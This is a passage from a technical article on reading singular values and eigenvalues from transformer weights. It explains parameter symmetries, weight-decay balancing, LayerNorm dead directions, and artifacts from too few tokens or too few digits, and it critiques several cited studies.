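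The same trick works for any head whose $W_Q$ has full rank. Singular value decomposition writes $W_Q = U \Sigma V^T$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. For any diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries, choosing $A = V \Sigma^{-1} D$ turns $W_Q$ into $UD$, whose singular values are the diagonal entries of $D$. Any $d_{head}$ positive numbers can therefore be the singular values of $W_Q$ in a model that behaves identically. A change of basis inside the head preserves only the rank of $W_Q$ and the subspace of the residual stream that it reads from. The same holds for $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, except that $W_O$ writes to its subspace instead of reading from it.

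The singular values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ do not determine those of their product, which also depend on how the strong directions of the two matrices line up. For example, if $W_Q = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, then $W_K = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ gives a product with singular values 4 and 1, while $W_K = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$ gives 2 and 2. Both versions of $W_K$ have the same singular values.

### Singular values of the products

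The remedy is to take the singular values of $W_Q W_K^T$ and $W_V W_O$. These are large matrices, 4096 by 4096 in a model like Llama 3 8B, but an analyst never has to build them. QR factorisation writes a tall matrix as a matrix with perpendicular columns of length one, times a small triangular matrix:

$$W_Q = Q_1 R_1, \qquad W_K = Q_2 R_2, \qquad W_Q W_K^T = Q_1 (R_1 R_2^T) Q_2^T$$

$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ preserve lengths, so the product has the same singular values as the $d_{head}$ by $d_{head}$ matrix $R_1 R_2^T$, plus the zeros forced by the head's limited width. Multiplying the singular vectors of $R_1 R_2^T$ by $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ gives the singular vectors of the product. The same method works for the value–output product, using factorisations of $W_V$ and $W_O^T$.

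A common shortcut is to compute the eigenvalues of $(W_Q^T W_Q)(W_K^T W_K)$, which are the squares of the non-zero singular values of $W_Q W_K^T$. Squaring loses half the digits of precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors then hide singular values below a few ten-thousandths of the largest, which an analyst needs to find dead directions.

The product is invariant only after the analyst folds the gain into $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. In a LayerNorm model, the analyst must also subtract the mean from each column of these folded matrices and from each row of $W_O$. If the head has biases, the analyst also appends the query bias $b_Q$ to $W_Q$ as an extra row, because it adds the term $b_Q W_K^T x_j^T$ to the score of token $j$. The analyst can drop the key bias.

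### Rotary encoding requires a family of products

A head with rotary encoding has a different query–key matrix for each distance $\delta$ between two tokens:

$$M_\delta = W_Q R_\delta W_K^T$$

The plain product $W_Q W_K^T$ is $M_0$, which gives only the score of a token with itself. It is still invariant, but it describes a small part of what the head does. With $W_Q = W_K = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, the singular values of $M_0$ are 4 and 1. At a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn,

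$$M_\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and both singular values are 2. The head prefers one direction when a token looks at itself and treats both directions equally at the other distance. An analyst who reports a single spectrum for such a head should therefore state which distance it belongs to.

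Computing the spectrum at many distances is still cheap. The two QR factorisations are the same for every $\delta$, so each new distance requires only the singular values of the small matrix $R_1 R_\delta R_2^T$. A finite set of matrices also determines the whole family. Write $W_Q^{(i)}$ and $W_K^{(i)}$ for the two columns that belong to rotary pair $i$, and $J$ for the quarter turn. Then

$$M_\delta = \sum_i \cos(\delta\varphi_i)\; W_Q^{(i)} W_K^{(i)T} + \sin(\delta\varphi_i)\; W_Q^{(i)} J\, W_K^{(i)T}$$

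A head with $d_{head} = 64$ has 32 pairs of dimensions, so 64 matrices of rank at most 2 determine its scores at every distance. The allowed changes of basis, which scale and rotate each pair separately, leave all 64 matrices unchanged.

Even with rotary encoding, a symmetry can change the singular values of $W_Q$. The change $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ is not a symmetry if the two coordinates form one rotary pair, but $\mathrm{diag}(1, 1, 0.01, 0.01)$ is a symmetry of a head with two pairs, and it makes a whole pair look dead in $W_Q$. If the head normalises its queries and keys, $A$ can only rotate and rescale uniformly, so the ratios between the singular values of $W_Q$ are invariant. However, the product of the query and key matrices no longer determines the scores of such a head, because the scores also depend on the lengths that the normalisation divides out.

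### Why training tends to balance the two matrices

The best argument for reading single matrices is that training does not pick a random point on the orbit. To see why, consider gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_Q W_K^T$. By the chain rule, the weights move as follows:

$$\dot W_Q = -G W_K, \qquad \dot W_K = -G^T W_Q$$

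The matrix $W_Q^T W_Q$ holds the dot products between the columns of $W_Q$. It and its counterpart for $W_K$ change at the same rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, W_Q^T W_Q = -W_K^T G^T W_Q - W_Q^T G W_K = \frac{d}{dt}\, W_K^T W_K$$

The difference $\Delta = W_Q^T W_Q - W_K^T W_K$ therefore keeps its starting value throughout training, whatever the data. By the same argument, $W_V^T W_V - W_O W_O^T$ also stays constant. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that for one head, under a full-rank condition, every conserved quantity is locally a function of these two differences. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove the corresponding result for layers with several heads.

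Weight decay removes the difference. If the loss includes the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\|W_Q\|^2 + \|W_K\|^2)$, where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, each matrix also shrinks at rate $\lambda$, and

$$\dot \Delta = -2\lambda \Delta, \qquad \Delta(t) = e^{-2\lambda t} \Delta(0)$$

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work out what the weights look like once $\Delta$ is zero. If $U S U'^T$ is the singular value decomposition of the product, then

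$$W_Q = U S^{1/2} O^T, \qquad W_K = U' S^{1/2} O^T$$

for some orthogonal matrix $O$. The singular values of each factor are the square roots of the product's, so an analyst can read the product's spectrum from $W_Q$ alone. Only a shared rotation $O$ remains free, and rotations do not affect singular values.

The diag example shows how weight decay moves the weights to this point. The original weights are balanced, and their squared entries sum to 10. After the change of basis the sum is about 10,008, so the penalty is much larger. Under weight decay, the mismatch in the second direction starts at about −10,000 and shrinks to less than 0.01 in size by the time $\lambda t$ reaches 7.

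Gradient flow gives partial balance even without weight decay. In the two-weight model $y = a \cdot b \cdot x$, it conserves $a^2 - b^2$. If training starts at $(0.5, 0.1)$ and the true slope is 6, the weights end nearly equal, at about $(2.47, 2.43)$. But if the true slope is 0.01, they end at about $(0.49, 0.02)$, although balanced weights would both be 0.1. The starting mismatch is negligible next to a large singular value but can dominate a small one. So without weight decay, the small singular values of a single matrix, which analysts interpret as noise or spare capacity, are the least reliable.

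### What the experiments show

If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are balanced, they should lose rank together. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, tested this on very small transformers with one or two attention layers, one head per layer and no feed-forward layers. The models learned to solve linear regression problems from 49 worked examples in the prompt. Ziyin trained them on 500 such prompts with Adam, using the full training set at every step, and varied the weight decay. Within a layer, the ranks of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ mirrored each other during training, and both were lower when weight decay was stronger. Ranks in different layers did not mirror each other. This supports the symmetry explanation, because the symmetry only links matrices within the same layer.

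The gradient formulas also imply that if some direction $n$ in the head has $W_Q n = 0$ and $W_K n = 0$, gradient descent never moves the weights in that direction again, because $G W_K n$ and $G^T W_Q n$ are zero too. Ziyin found that noise can push weights into such states without weight decay. In a product of two 200 by 200 matrices trained on noisy data, stronger gradient noise led to lower rank. The effect disappeared when residual connections removed the rotation symmetry.

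Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They trained 125-million-parameter language models on 10 billion tokens and varied the weight decay on the attention matrices separately from the decay on the other weights. Stronger attention decay lowered the rank of both products, measured as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. The effect on quality was small. With a decay of 0.1 on the feed-forward weights, test perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with an attention decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25.

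In these experiments weight decay moves the weights along the orbit to the balanced point, which doesn't change the model's behaviour, and it also shrinks the product itself. Kobayashi and colleagues show that for balanced weights the penalty equals $\lambda$ times the sum of the product's singular values. In a two-layer linear model with uncorrelated inputs, a singular value $s$ in the data becomes $s - \lambda$ in the product, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda$. The same penalty on a single unfactored matrix would only divide every singular value by $1 + \lambda$. A low-rank product is a real property of what the head computes, but its rank depends on the training recipe as well as the data.

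The size of the effect varies between recipes. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also found that the rank of both products falls as weight decay rises, but the default decay of 0.1 left them close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product.

### Where the balance breaks down

The derivation assumes gradient flow, but most language models train with AdamW. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the rates of change of $W_Q^T W_Q$ and $W_K^T W_K$ no longer match exactly. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that AdamW has no guarantee of exponential convergence to balance. In their two-layer models the mismatch still vanished, and it vanished faster with stronger weight decay. Plain stochastic gradient descent also departs from gradient flow, because its steps have a finite size. When Nguyen and Montúfar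 trained a language model with it, the conserved quantities stayed approximately constant, but for some blocks of weights they drifted during long training.

Short training runs, such as those in many small-scale studies, may also end well before the weights are balanced. Under the exponential rule alone, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 30% of the initial mismatch remains after 20,000 steps and about 0.25% after 100,000.

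Rotary encoding weakens the conservation law because the query–key symmetry can now only scale and rotate each pair of dimensions. The scaling guarantees only that $\|W_Q^{(i)}\|^2 - \|W_K^{(i)}\|^2$ stays constant for each pair $i$. For $d_{head} = 64$ this gives 32 conserved numbers, compared with 2,080 for a head without rotary encoding. Weight decay equalizes the two matrices' norms in each pair, but their singular values can still differ. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different approach. Under rotary encoding, it derives the expected constraints for $W_V$ and $W_O$, but its constraints for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are not enough to guarantee a conserved quantity.

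Kobayashi and colleagues compared the lengths of matching query and key vectors in the first head of every layer of Llama 2 7B, which uses rotary encoding. Most were nearly equal, but the weaker law for rotary pairs predicts something close to this, so it does not establish full balance. They also compared $\tfrac12(\|W_Q\|^2 + \|W_K\|^2)$ with the sum of the product's singular values, which are equal only for balanced weights, and found that the two almost matched for all heads. This is better evidence, but large singular values dominate both quantities. For example, if $W_Q = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.1)$ and $W_K = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.001)$, the two quantities differ by only 0.1%, even though the small singular value of $W_Q$ is ten times what balance would give.

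Biases and gains also affect the balance. In a head with biases, the conserved difference is computed from the matrices with their bias rows attached, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can have different singular values even when the head is fully balanced. The law also applies to the weights the optimiser updates, before the gain is folded in. Folding multiplies the rows of both matrices by the gain, so the folded matrices are generally no longer balanced.

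Nguyen and Montúfar show that when several query heads share one key matrix, $W_K^T W_K$ balances the sum of $W_Q^T W_Q$ over the group. If a group has four identical query heads, the singular values of $W_K$ are twice those of each $W_Q$. If the heads differ, one head's $W_Q$ can be weak in a direction where the other three are strong, and its singular values are then not the square roots of any simple quantity.

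A more basic problem is that model files usually store the query matrices of all heads side by side as one large matrix, and analysts often take the spectrum of that. Suppose that a layer has two heads with $d_{head} = 1$ and $d = 2$. Head 1 has $W_Q = W_K = (1, 0)^T$. Head 2 has $W_Q = (1, 0)^T$ and $W_K = (0, 1)^T$. Both heads are perfectly balanced, but the stacked matrices are

$$W_Q^{all} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K^{all} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

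The singular values are $\sqrt{2}$ and 0 for the queries and 1 and 1 for the keys. The zero means only that both heads read their queries from the same direction, not that either head has a dead direction. Multiplying the stacked matrices does not help, because $W_Q^{all} (W_K^{all})^T$ adds up the products of different heads, and no head computes its scores from that sum. The stacked value–output product is more useful because it determines what the layer writes when all heads attend to the same token.

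So the defence holds best for single heads without rotary encoding, biases or shared keys, after long training with weight decay. Few current language models meet these conditions on the query–key side. An analyst could check the balance before relying on it, but checking requires both matrices, and an analyst with both can compute the singular values of their product directly.

### Testing a statistic with random transformations

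An analyst can check any quantity read from the weights, including ones for which nobody has worked out the algebra, by moving the model to random points on its orbit:

1. Draw a random symmetry transformation. For a head without rotary encoding, take $A = O_1 D O_2$ with random orthogonal matrices $O_1$ and $O_2$, and a diagonal matrix $D$ with entries between 0.1 and 10. Use a separate random matrix for the value–output pair. With rotary encoding, draw a stretch and a turn for each query–key pair. Reorder the heads and, after folding the gains, rotate the residual stream.
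2. Apply it in 64-bit arithmetic and confirm that the model's output probabilities are the same up to rounding. If they are not, the transformation is wrong for this architecture.
3. Recompute the statistic, repeat with new random draws, and discard the statistic if it moves by more than rounding error.

For an RMSNorm model without rotary encoding and with the gains folded in, the results for some common statistics are as follows.

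| Statistic | Change of basis inside the heads | Rotation of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values or effective rank of one head's $W_Q$ | Changes | Stays the same |
| Singular values of $W_Q$ stacked over heads | Change | Stay the same |
| Length of one column of $W_Q$ | Changes | Stays the same |
| Individual entries of $W_Q W_K^T$ | Stay the same | Change |
| Singular values of $W_Q W_K^T$ | Stay the same | Stay the same |

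The "degree of symmetry" in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also fails the test, though less obviously. For each eigenvector of $W_Q^T W_Q$, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues compared the squared strength of the queries with that of the keys, and counted the directions in which the two differ by less than a threshold. They intended the count to show how many directions both matrices have lost, and found similar values in two pretrained vision transformers, one with 80 million parameters and one with 300 million. In the diag example, the count is 2 out of 2 for the original weights, although neither direction is lost, and 1 out of 2 after the change of basis. The count measures balance between queries and keys rather than rank, and it depends on the choice of equivalent weights.

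The test's transformations must cover the whole symmetry group. François and Ravera allow only shared rotations for the query–key pair, not every invertible $A$. Rotations preserve the singular values of $W_Q$, so a test limited to rotations would wrongly pass these values, even though they are the statistic that fails the full test most clearly.

Zeros that the architecture forces also pass this test, so the analyst still needs the comparison with an untrained model.

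An analyst comparing models that share an architecture and a training recipe could reasonably object that the test is too strict, because training would never produce a head as lopsided as $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0.01)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(2, 100)$. Such models probably all lie near the same kind of point on their orbits. The objection doesn't hold when the recipes differ. If one model trained with weight decay and another without it, the spectra of their $W_Q$ matrices can differ even though the products are identical.

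### Three ways to remove the dependence

Computing invariant quantities is the simplest remedy and involves no arbitrary choices, but it leaves out information. For example, two heads can have query–key products with identical singular values and still attend to completely different tokens. To decide whether two models compute the same function, an analyst needs richer invariants. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Curvature Meets Bispectrum*, combine a geometric and an algebraic invariant of multi-head attention for this purpose. They report that the combination is much faster than using the algebraic invariant alone.

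Another option is to convert every model to the same standard form before reading its matrices. François and Ravera describe this for the value–output pair. In the notation used here, if the product is $U \Sigma V^T$, they set

$$W_V = U \Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad W_O = \Sigma^{1/2} V^T$$

The model still runs on ordinary transformer code, and each of the head's $d_{head}$ coordinates now corresponds to one singular direction. This form is also balanced, so weight decay would bring the pair to it, up to a rotation. The form is not quite unique, because the sign of each singular direction is arbitrary, and if two singular values are equal, any rotation between their directions is equally valid. If two singular values are merely close, a little further training can rotate their directions a long way, so the matrices before and after look very different although the head has barely changed.

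The same form works for the query–key pair without rotary encoding. With rotary encoding, this form would mix coordinates that rotate at different speeds, which would change the attention scores. An analyst can instead rescale each rotary pair until its query and key parts have equal norms, then rotate it until its two query columns are perpendicular.

François and Ravera also propose the more radical step of rewriting the model so that the products are its parameters, which removes the redundant directions. But a freely trained $d$ by $d$ matrix can exceed rank $d_{head}$, so the training procedure has to either reduce its rank after each update or store it as two factors, and storing two factors restores the redundancy. Storing the full product also takes more memory. With $d = 4096$ and $d_{head} = 128$, one product has about 16.8 million entries, compared with about 1 million for the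 two factors combined. François and Ravera report no experiments and do not claim that the rewritten model trains faster or better.

Rewriting a trained model in new variables does not change its behaviour, but training in those variables could produce a different model. Kobayashi and colleagues show with a linear model that ordinary weight decay favours low-rank products only because it acts on two factors. The same penalty applied directly to the product would not have this effect. The singular values of the products are usually enough for reading an existing model's weights, and the standard form is worth the extra work when a tool needs the separate matrices as input.

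## Which near-zero values does the architecture itself produce?

An architectural zero is a singular value or eigenvalue that a model's design forces to be zero, whatever the training data. Random symmetry transformations cannot expose these zeros. In a transformer, they come mainly from narrow attention heads and from LayerNorm's mean subtraction. The softmax causes a related artifact, which usually appears as a large value. An analyst can also introduce false zeros by sampling too little text or computing with too few digits.

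### Narrow heads

A head's query–key and value–output products have rank at most $d_{head}$, so in GPT-2 at least 704 of each product's 768 singular values are zero. Software rarely returns them as exact zeros. In 32-bit arithmetic they come out at around $10^{-7}$ of the largest singular value, and on a logarithmic plot they can look like a long tail of weak directions.

The remedy is to keep only the $d_{head}$ largest values and compare the effective rank with $d_{head}$, not $d$. By the entropy formula, a head of GPT-2's size ($d_{head} = 64$, $d = 768$) with random weights has an effective rank of about 63. A trained head with an effective rank of 40 is about a third below that. An analyst who compared 40 with 768 would conclude that the head ignores 95% of its dimensions, although most of that reduction comes from the architecture.

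Sharing values between heads also limits the rank of the stacked value–output product, which is the sum of the heads' products. In GPT-2, the 12 heads have a combined width of 768, so this sum can have full rank. In Llama 3 8B, the 8 value heads in each layer have a combined width of only 1,024, so at least 3,072 of the sum's 4,096 singular values are zero.

### Shifts that the softmax ignores

Adding the same vector $v$ to every token's unembedding vector does not change the probabilities, but it can change the spectrum a great deal. Start with an unembedding whose $V$ token vectors average to zero, and write $\mathbf{1}$ for a row of ones. Then

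$$(W_U + v^T\mathbf{1})(W_U + v^T\mathbf{1})^T = W_U W_U^T + V\, v^T v$$

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a shift of length 1 makes the largest singular value at least $\sqrt{50257} \approx 224$.

This happens in Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, where *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the average unembedding vector lines up with the top singular vector. Subtracting the average reduced the gap at the top of the spectrum.

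Plain gradient descent would never move this average. For a single prediction, token $t$'s vector has the gradient $(p_t - y_t)h$, where $p_t$ is the predicted probability and $y_t$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Both $p_t$ and $y_t$ sum to one over the vocabulary, so the gradients sum to zero. But the Adam optimiser rescales each entry's gradient separately, so the gradients no longer cancel and the average drifts. This drift can become large. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), the average logit diverged at high learning rates in ordinary training runs, while a method that resets the average vector to zero kept the logits small.

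An analyst can remove the shift from a finished model by subtracting the average over the vocabulary:

$$W_U \to W_U\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{V}\mathbf{1}^T\mathbf{1}\Big)$$

Subtracting the average also works on outputs. Many commercial models return log-probabilities instead of logits, and the two differ only by a constant shared by all tokens. So, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out, subtracting the average from either gives the same numbers.

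### The LayerNorm kernel direction

LayerNorm's output is $y = \hat{x} \odot \gamma + \beta$, where the entries of $\hat{x} = (z - \mu)/\sigma$ sum to zero for every input. Suppose that no gain is zero. Dividing each entry of $y$ by its gain and adding up the results gives

$$\sum_k \frac{y_k}{\gamma_k} = \sum_k \hat{x}_k + \sum_k \frac{\beta_k}{\gamma_k} = \sum_k \frac{\beta_k}{\gamma_k}$$

The left side is the dot product of $y$ with $\gamma^{-1} = (1/\gamma_1, \dots, 1/\gamma_d)$, and the right side does not depend on the input. The output of LayerNorm therefore never varies in the direction $\gamma^{-1}$, and its covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero in that direction, on any text and at any stage of training.

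For example, take $\gamma = (1, 2, 4)$ and $\beta = 0$, so that $\gamma^{-1} = (1, 0.5, 0.25)$. LayerNorm maps $(1, 2, 3)$ to about $(-1.22, 0, 4.90)$ and $(3, 0, 0)$ to about $(1.41, -1.41, -2.83)$. Both outputs have a dot product of zero with $\gamma^{-1}$.

*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026), the companion theory preprint, also covers gains of zero. If $\gamma_k = 0$, coordinate $k$ of the output is always $\beta_k$, so that coordinate is the dead direction.

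RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so it does not force any direction of its output to have zero variance. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the output covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1^2, \dots, \gamma_d^2)$, which has no zero eigenvalue unless a gain is zero. A particular model or text can still produce small eigenvalues after RMSNorm, but the architecture does not require them.

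*ReZero is All You Need* (2020) found that LayerNorm's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, has two vanishing singular values. This is because the output doesn't change when a constant is added to all the input entries or when they are stretched around their mean. But the stretching direction is different for every input, so it doesn't force a zero in the covariance over a whole text.

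### A free component in every reading matrix

The kernel direction also affects the weights. Let $W$ be a matrix that reads the output $y$ of a LayerNorm, and add any multiple of $\gamma^{-1}$ to each of its columns. For a row vector $u$ that holds these multiples,

$$y\big(W + (\gamma^{-1})^T u\big) = yW + c\,u, \qquad c = \sum_k \frac{\beta_k}{\gamma_k}$$

The extra term $c\,u$ is the same for every token, so subtracting it from the layer's bias restores the original output (no change is needed if $c = 0$). The part of $W$ along $\gamma^{-1}$ therefore acts only as a bias. The freedom to change this part also produces flat directions in the Fisher matrix.

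A small example shows what the free component does to a spectrum. With $d = 2$, gains of 1 and no bias, LayerNorm returns either $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$ whenever its two inputs differ. Consider the reading matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + t & t \\ t & 1 + t \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix leaves both possible input vectors unchanged for every $t$, but its singular values are 1 and $|1 + 2t|$. With $t = 0$, both are 1. With $t = -0.5$, they are 1 and 0, and an analyst would call the matrix low-rank. With $t = 50$, they are 1 and 101, and the analyst would report one dominant direction.

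The free component also matters for fine-tuning. Engineers often freeze a model's weights and train a low-rank matrix to add to them. Any part of this matrix that reads from the kernel direction can learn only a bias.

### Folding and centring

The following steps remove these freedoms without changing the model's probabilities. They apply to models with a LayerNorm before every reading matrix, including the unembedding. Here $b$ is the bias of the reading layer, and $\mathbf{1}$ has as many entries as the matrix requires.

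1. Fold the gain and bias of each LayerNorm into the matrices that read from it: $W \to \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W$ and $b \to b + \beta W$, using the old $W$ in the second formula.
2. Remove the mean direction from every reading matrix: $W \to \big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^T\mathbf{1}\big)W$.
3. Remove it from every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream: $W \to W\big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^T\mathbf{1}\big)$.
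4. Centre the unembedding over the vocabulary: $W_U \to W_U\big(I - \tfrac{1}{V}\mathbf{1}^T\mathbf{1}\big)$.

Folding has to come before the projection in step 2. After folding, the kernel direction is $\mathbf{1}$ for every layer. Projecting out $\gamma^{-1}$ first and folding afterwards generally leaves some of the mean direction in the matrix, because folding scales the coordinates by different amounts.

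Folding is necessary even when the unembedding is centred. He et al. note that the lengths and directions of the token vectors still depend on how training divided each coordinate's scale between the final gain and the unembedding.

TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the inside of transformers, automates the procedure. Its notes, *further comments*, derive the formulas, and its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* applies them by default. According to the documentation, users should switch off the centring of reading matrices for models with RMSNorm. Such a model can use the mean of the residual stream like any other direction, so removing the mean changes what the model computes.

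The smallest singular value of a raw $W_{in}$ may depend partly on the arbitrary free component, but centring in step 2 always makes it exactly zero. Researchers who publish a spectrum should therefore say whether they processed the weights. In a model with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, the processed matrices have at least the following numbers of zero singular values.

| Matrix | Size | Forced zeros |
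|---|---|---|
| Query–key or value–output product of one head | 768 × 768 | 704 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ or $W_O$, with all heads stacked | 768 × 768 | 1 |
| $W_{in}$ | 768 × 3,072 | 1 |
| $W_{out}$ | 3,072 × 768 | 1 |
| Unembedding | 768 × 50,257 | 1 |
| Covariance of a LayerNorm's output | 768 × 768 | 1 |
| Covariance of the logits | 50,257 × 50,257 | 49,490 |

### Measurements on 14 trained models

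In the main test of the kernel direction, a preprint titled *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) examined 14 pretrained models. Nine use LayerNorm (two Pythia language models and seven vision models), and five are Qwen and Gemma models that use RMSNorm. For each model, they ran text or images through the network, computed the covariance of the final normalisation's outputs, and found the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. They then took the absolute cosine of the angle between this direction and $\gamma^{-1}$, which is 1 when the two are parallel.

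The cosine was at least 0.9999 in all nine LayerNorm models. In the RMSNorm models it ranged from 0.004 to 0.097. Two random directions in these models would typically have a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02. The values for the two Gemma models, 0.080 and 0.097, are several times larger, which may reflect a weak relation to the gain, but they are far too small to indicate a zero forced by the architecture.

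According to the preprint's abstract, the LayerNorm result comes from models at random initialisation, but the numbers must come from trained models. At initialisation every gain is 1, so $\gamma^{-1}$ points in the same direction as $\mathbf{1}$. In the image classifier ViT-B/16, the measured dead direction had a cosine of 1.000 with $\gamma^{-1}$ and only 0.007 with $\mathbf{1}$, which is possible only after training has changed the gains. Trained models make the test more informative because they can distinguish the exact formula from the simpler guess that the dead direction is always $\mathbf{1}$. Across eight Pythia-1B training checkpoints, the cosine with $\gamma^{-1}$ stayed at 0.998 or above, while the cosine with $\mathbf{1}$ fell from 1.000 to 0.991 as the gains spread out.

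The zero follows from a short proof, so the experiment mostly checks the measuring procedure. Five of the vision models gave the same direction on random noise as on photographs, as the proof requires. If an analyst finds that the smallest direction after a LayerNorm is not $\gamma^{-1}$, the code probably contains an error.

### Does training deepen the zero?

Shirodkar and Narayanan also compared trained models with an untrained, randomly initialised baseline. They report that training deepens the dead direction about a thousandfold along the predicted coordinate. But in their data, the variance along $\gamma^{-1}$ is zero both before and after training, so it cannot become smaller.

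The confusion comes from the matrix they used for this comparison. They took the vectors entering each attention layer, stacked them as the $N$ rows of a matrix $X$, and computed the raw second moment $A = X^TX/N$ without subtracting the average vector. With $u = \gamma^{-1}/\|\gamma^{-1}\|$, they then calculated

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{min}(A)}{u A u^T}$$

where $\lambda_{min}(A)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $A$. $\Delta$ is near 0 if $u$ is the smallest direction, and near 1 if some other direction is far smaller. In untrained Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the median was between −0.025 and −0.010. In the trained models it was at least 0.999.

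A raw second moment equals the variance plus the square of the average. Along $u$ the variance is zero and the average is the component of LayerNorm's bias, so

$$u A u^T = 0 + (\beta u^T)^2$$

In the first block of Pythia-70M, training raised the value along $\gamma^{-1}$ from zero to 2.40, which means the bias has a component of about 1.55 along $u$. The smallest eigenvalue of $A$ was 0.00196, about 1,200 times smaller, and belonged to another direction.

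The untrained baseline is not very informative either. Before training, the bias is zero and both numbers in the ratio are zero apart from rounding, so $\Delta$ compares two rounding errors. A model can also score near 1 without training. Untrained RMSNorm models scored between 0.80 and 0.97, because $\gamma^{-1}$ is an ordinary direction for them and the smallest eigenvalue is naturally lower than the value for an ordinary direction.

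The Pythia-70M numbers also show that the covariance in that block has only one eigenvalue that is exactly zero, the one LayerNorm forces. Adding the outer product of the mean with itself to a covariance cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue above the covariance's second-smallest, so the second-smallest here is at least 0.00196. To find out whether training created other weak directions, an analyst could compare the second-smallest eigenvalue, as a fraction of the average eigenvalue, in trained and untrained models on the same text.

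The average vector can also hide the kernel direction. For ViT-B/16, the raw second moment gave a cosine of 0.54 with $\gamma^{-1}$, compared with 1.000 for the covariance. The analyst therefore has to subtract the average vector over all tokens. Subtracting the mean of each vector's own entries instead would create a zero along $\mathbf{1}$ in any model.

### Too few tokens

A covariance computed from $N$ tokens has rank at most $N - 1$, so 500 tokens leave at least 269 zero eigenvalues in a 768-dimensional model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed the same effect with logits from Pythia-1.4B, where $d = 2048$. Each new prompt added another substantial singular value up to 2,048 prompts, after which further prompts added none.

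Small eigenvalues remain too low even when $N$ is larger than $d$. If the true covariance is the identity, so that every eigenvalue should be 1, random-matrix theory puts the smallest measured eigenvalue at about

$$\Big(1 - \sqrt{d/N}\Big)^2$$

With $d = 768$, this gives 0.015 for 1,000 tokens and 0.81 for 76,800 tokens. Neighbouring tokens in a text are also related to each other, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count.

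Shirodkar and Narayanan recommend 100 samples per dimension, or about 410,000 tokens when $d = 4096$. To support this, they measured the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of a 512-dimensional gradient matrix ten times in a fixed image model. The standard deviation was 110% of the mean with 2.5 samples per dimension, 66% with 12.5, and below 1% with 98. But the last setting used the entire dataset, so all ten measurements had the same images and were bound to agree. A separate calibration with resampled data supports the rule for matrices without extremely small eigenvalues, but the rule failed for matrices that have them. Their own 14-model study used only 12 to 85 tokens per dimension for the language models. Samples this small make the small values uncertain, except for the LayerNorm zero, which is exact in any sample.

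### Too few digits

Forming a covariance squares the activations, so accumulating it in 32-bit arithmetic imposes a rounding limit of about 0.0003 times the largest singular value. The eigenvalue shortcut for a head's products has the same kind of limit. In large models, a few extremely strong residual-stream directions raise the limit. In Qwen3.6-27B, the largest singular value is about 16,000, so the limit is about 5, while the smallest values in the network are about 0.5. Accumulating in 64-bit arithmetic lowers the limit by a factor of about 20,000.

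Low precision in the model's own computation can also produce zeros. When Shirodkar and Narayanan ran Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B in a common 16-bit format, the smallest singular value was zero after every block, even with a 64-bit covariance. Running the models in 32-bit arithmetic gave non-zero values and full rank everywhere.

Carlini and colleagues ran into the same problem with the smallest GPT-2, which appeared to use only 757 of its 768 dimensions but used all of them in 64-bit arithmetic. An analyst can test a suspicious zero by repeating the measurement at higher precision. A zero produced by the architecture shrinks along with the rounding error, whereas a value that is small but not zero settles at a fixed positive number.

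### Gemma 4 and the choice of input

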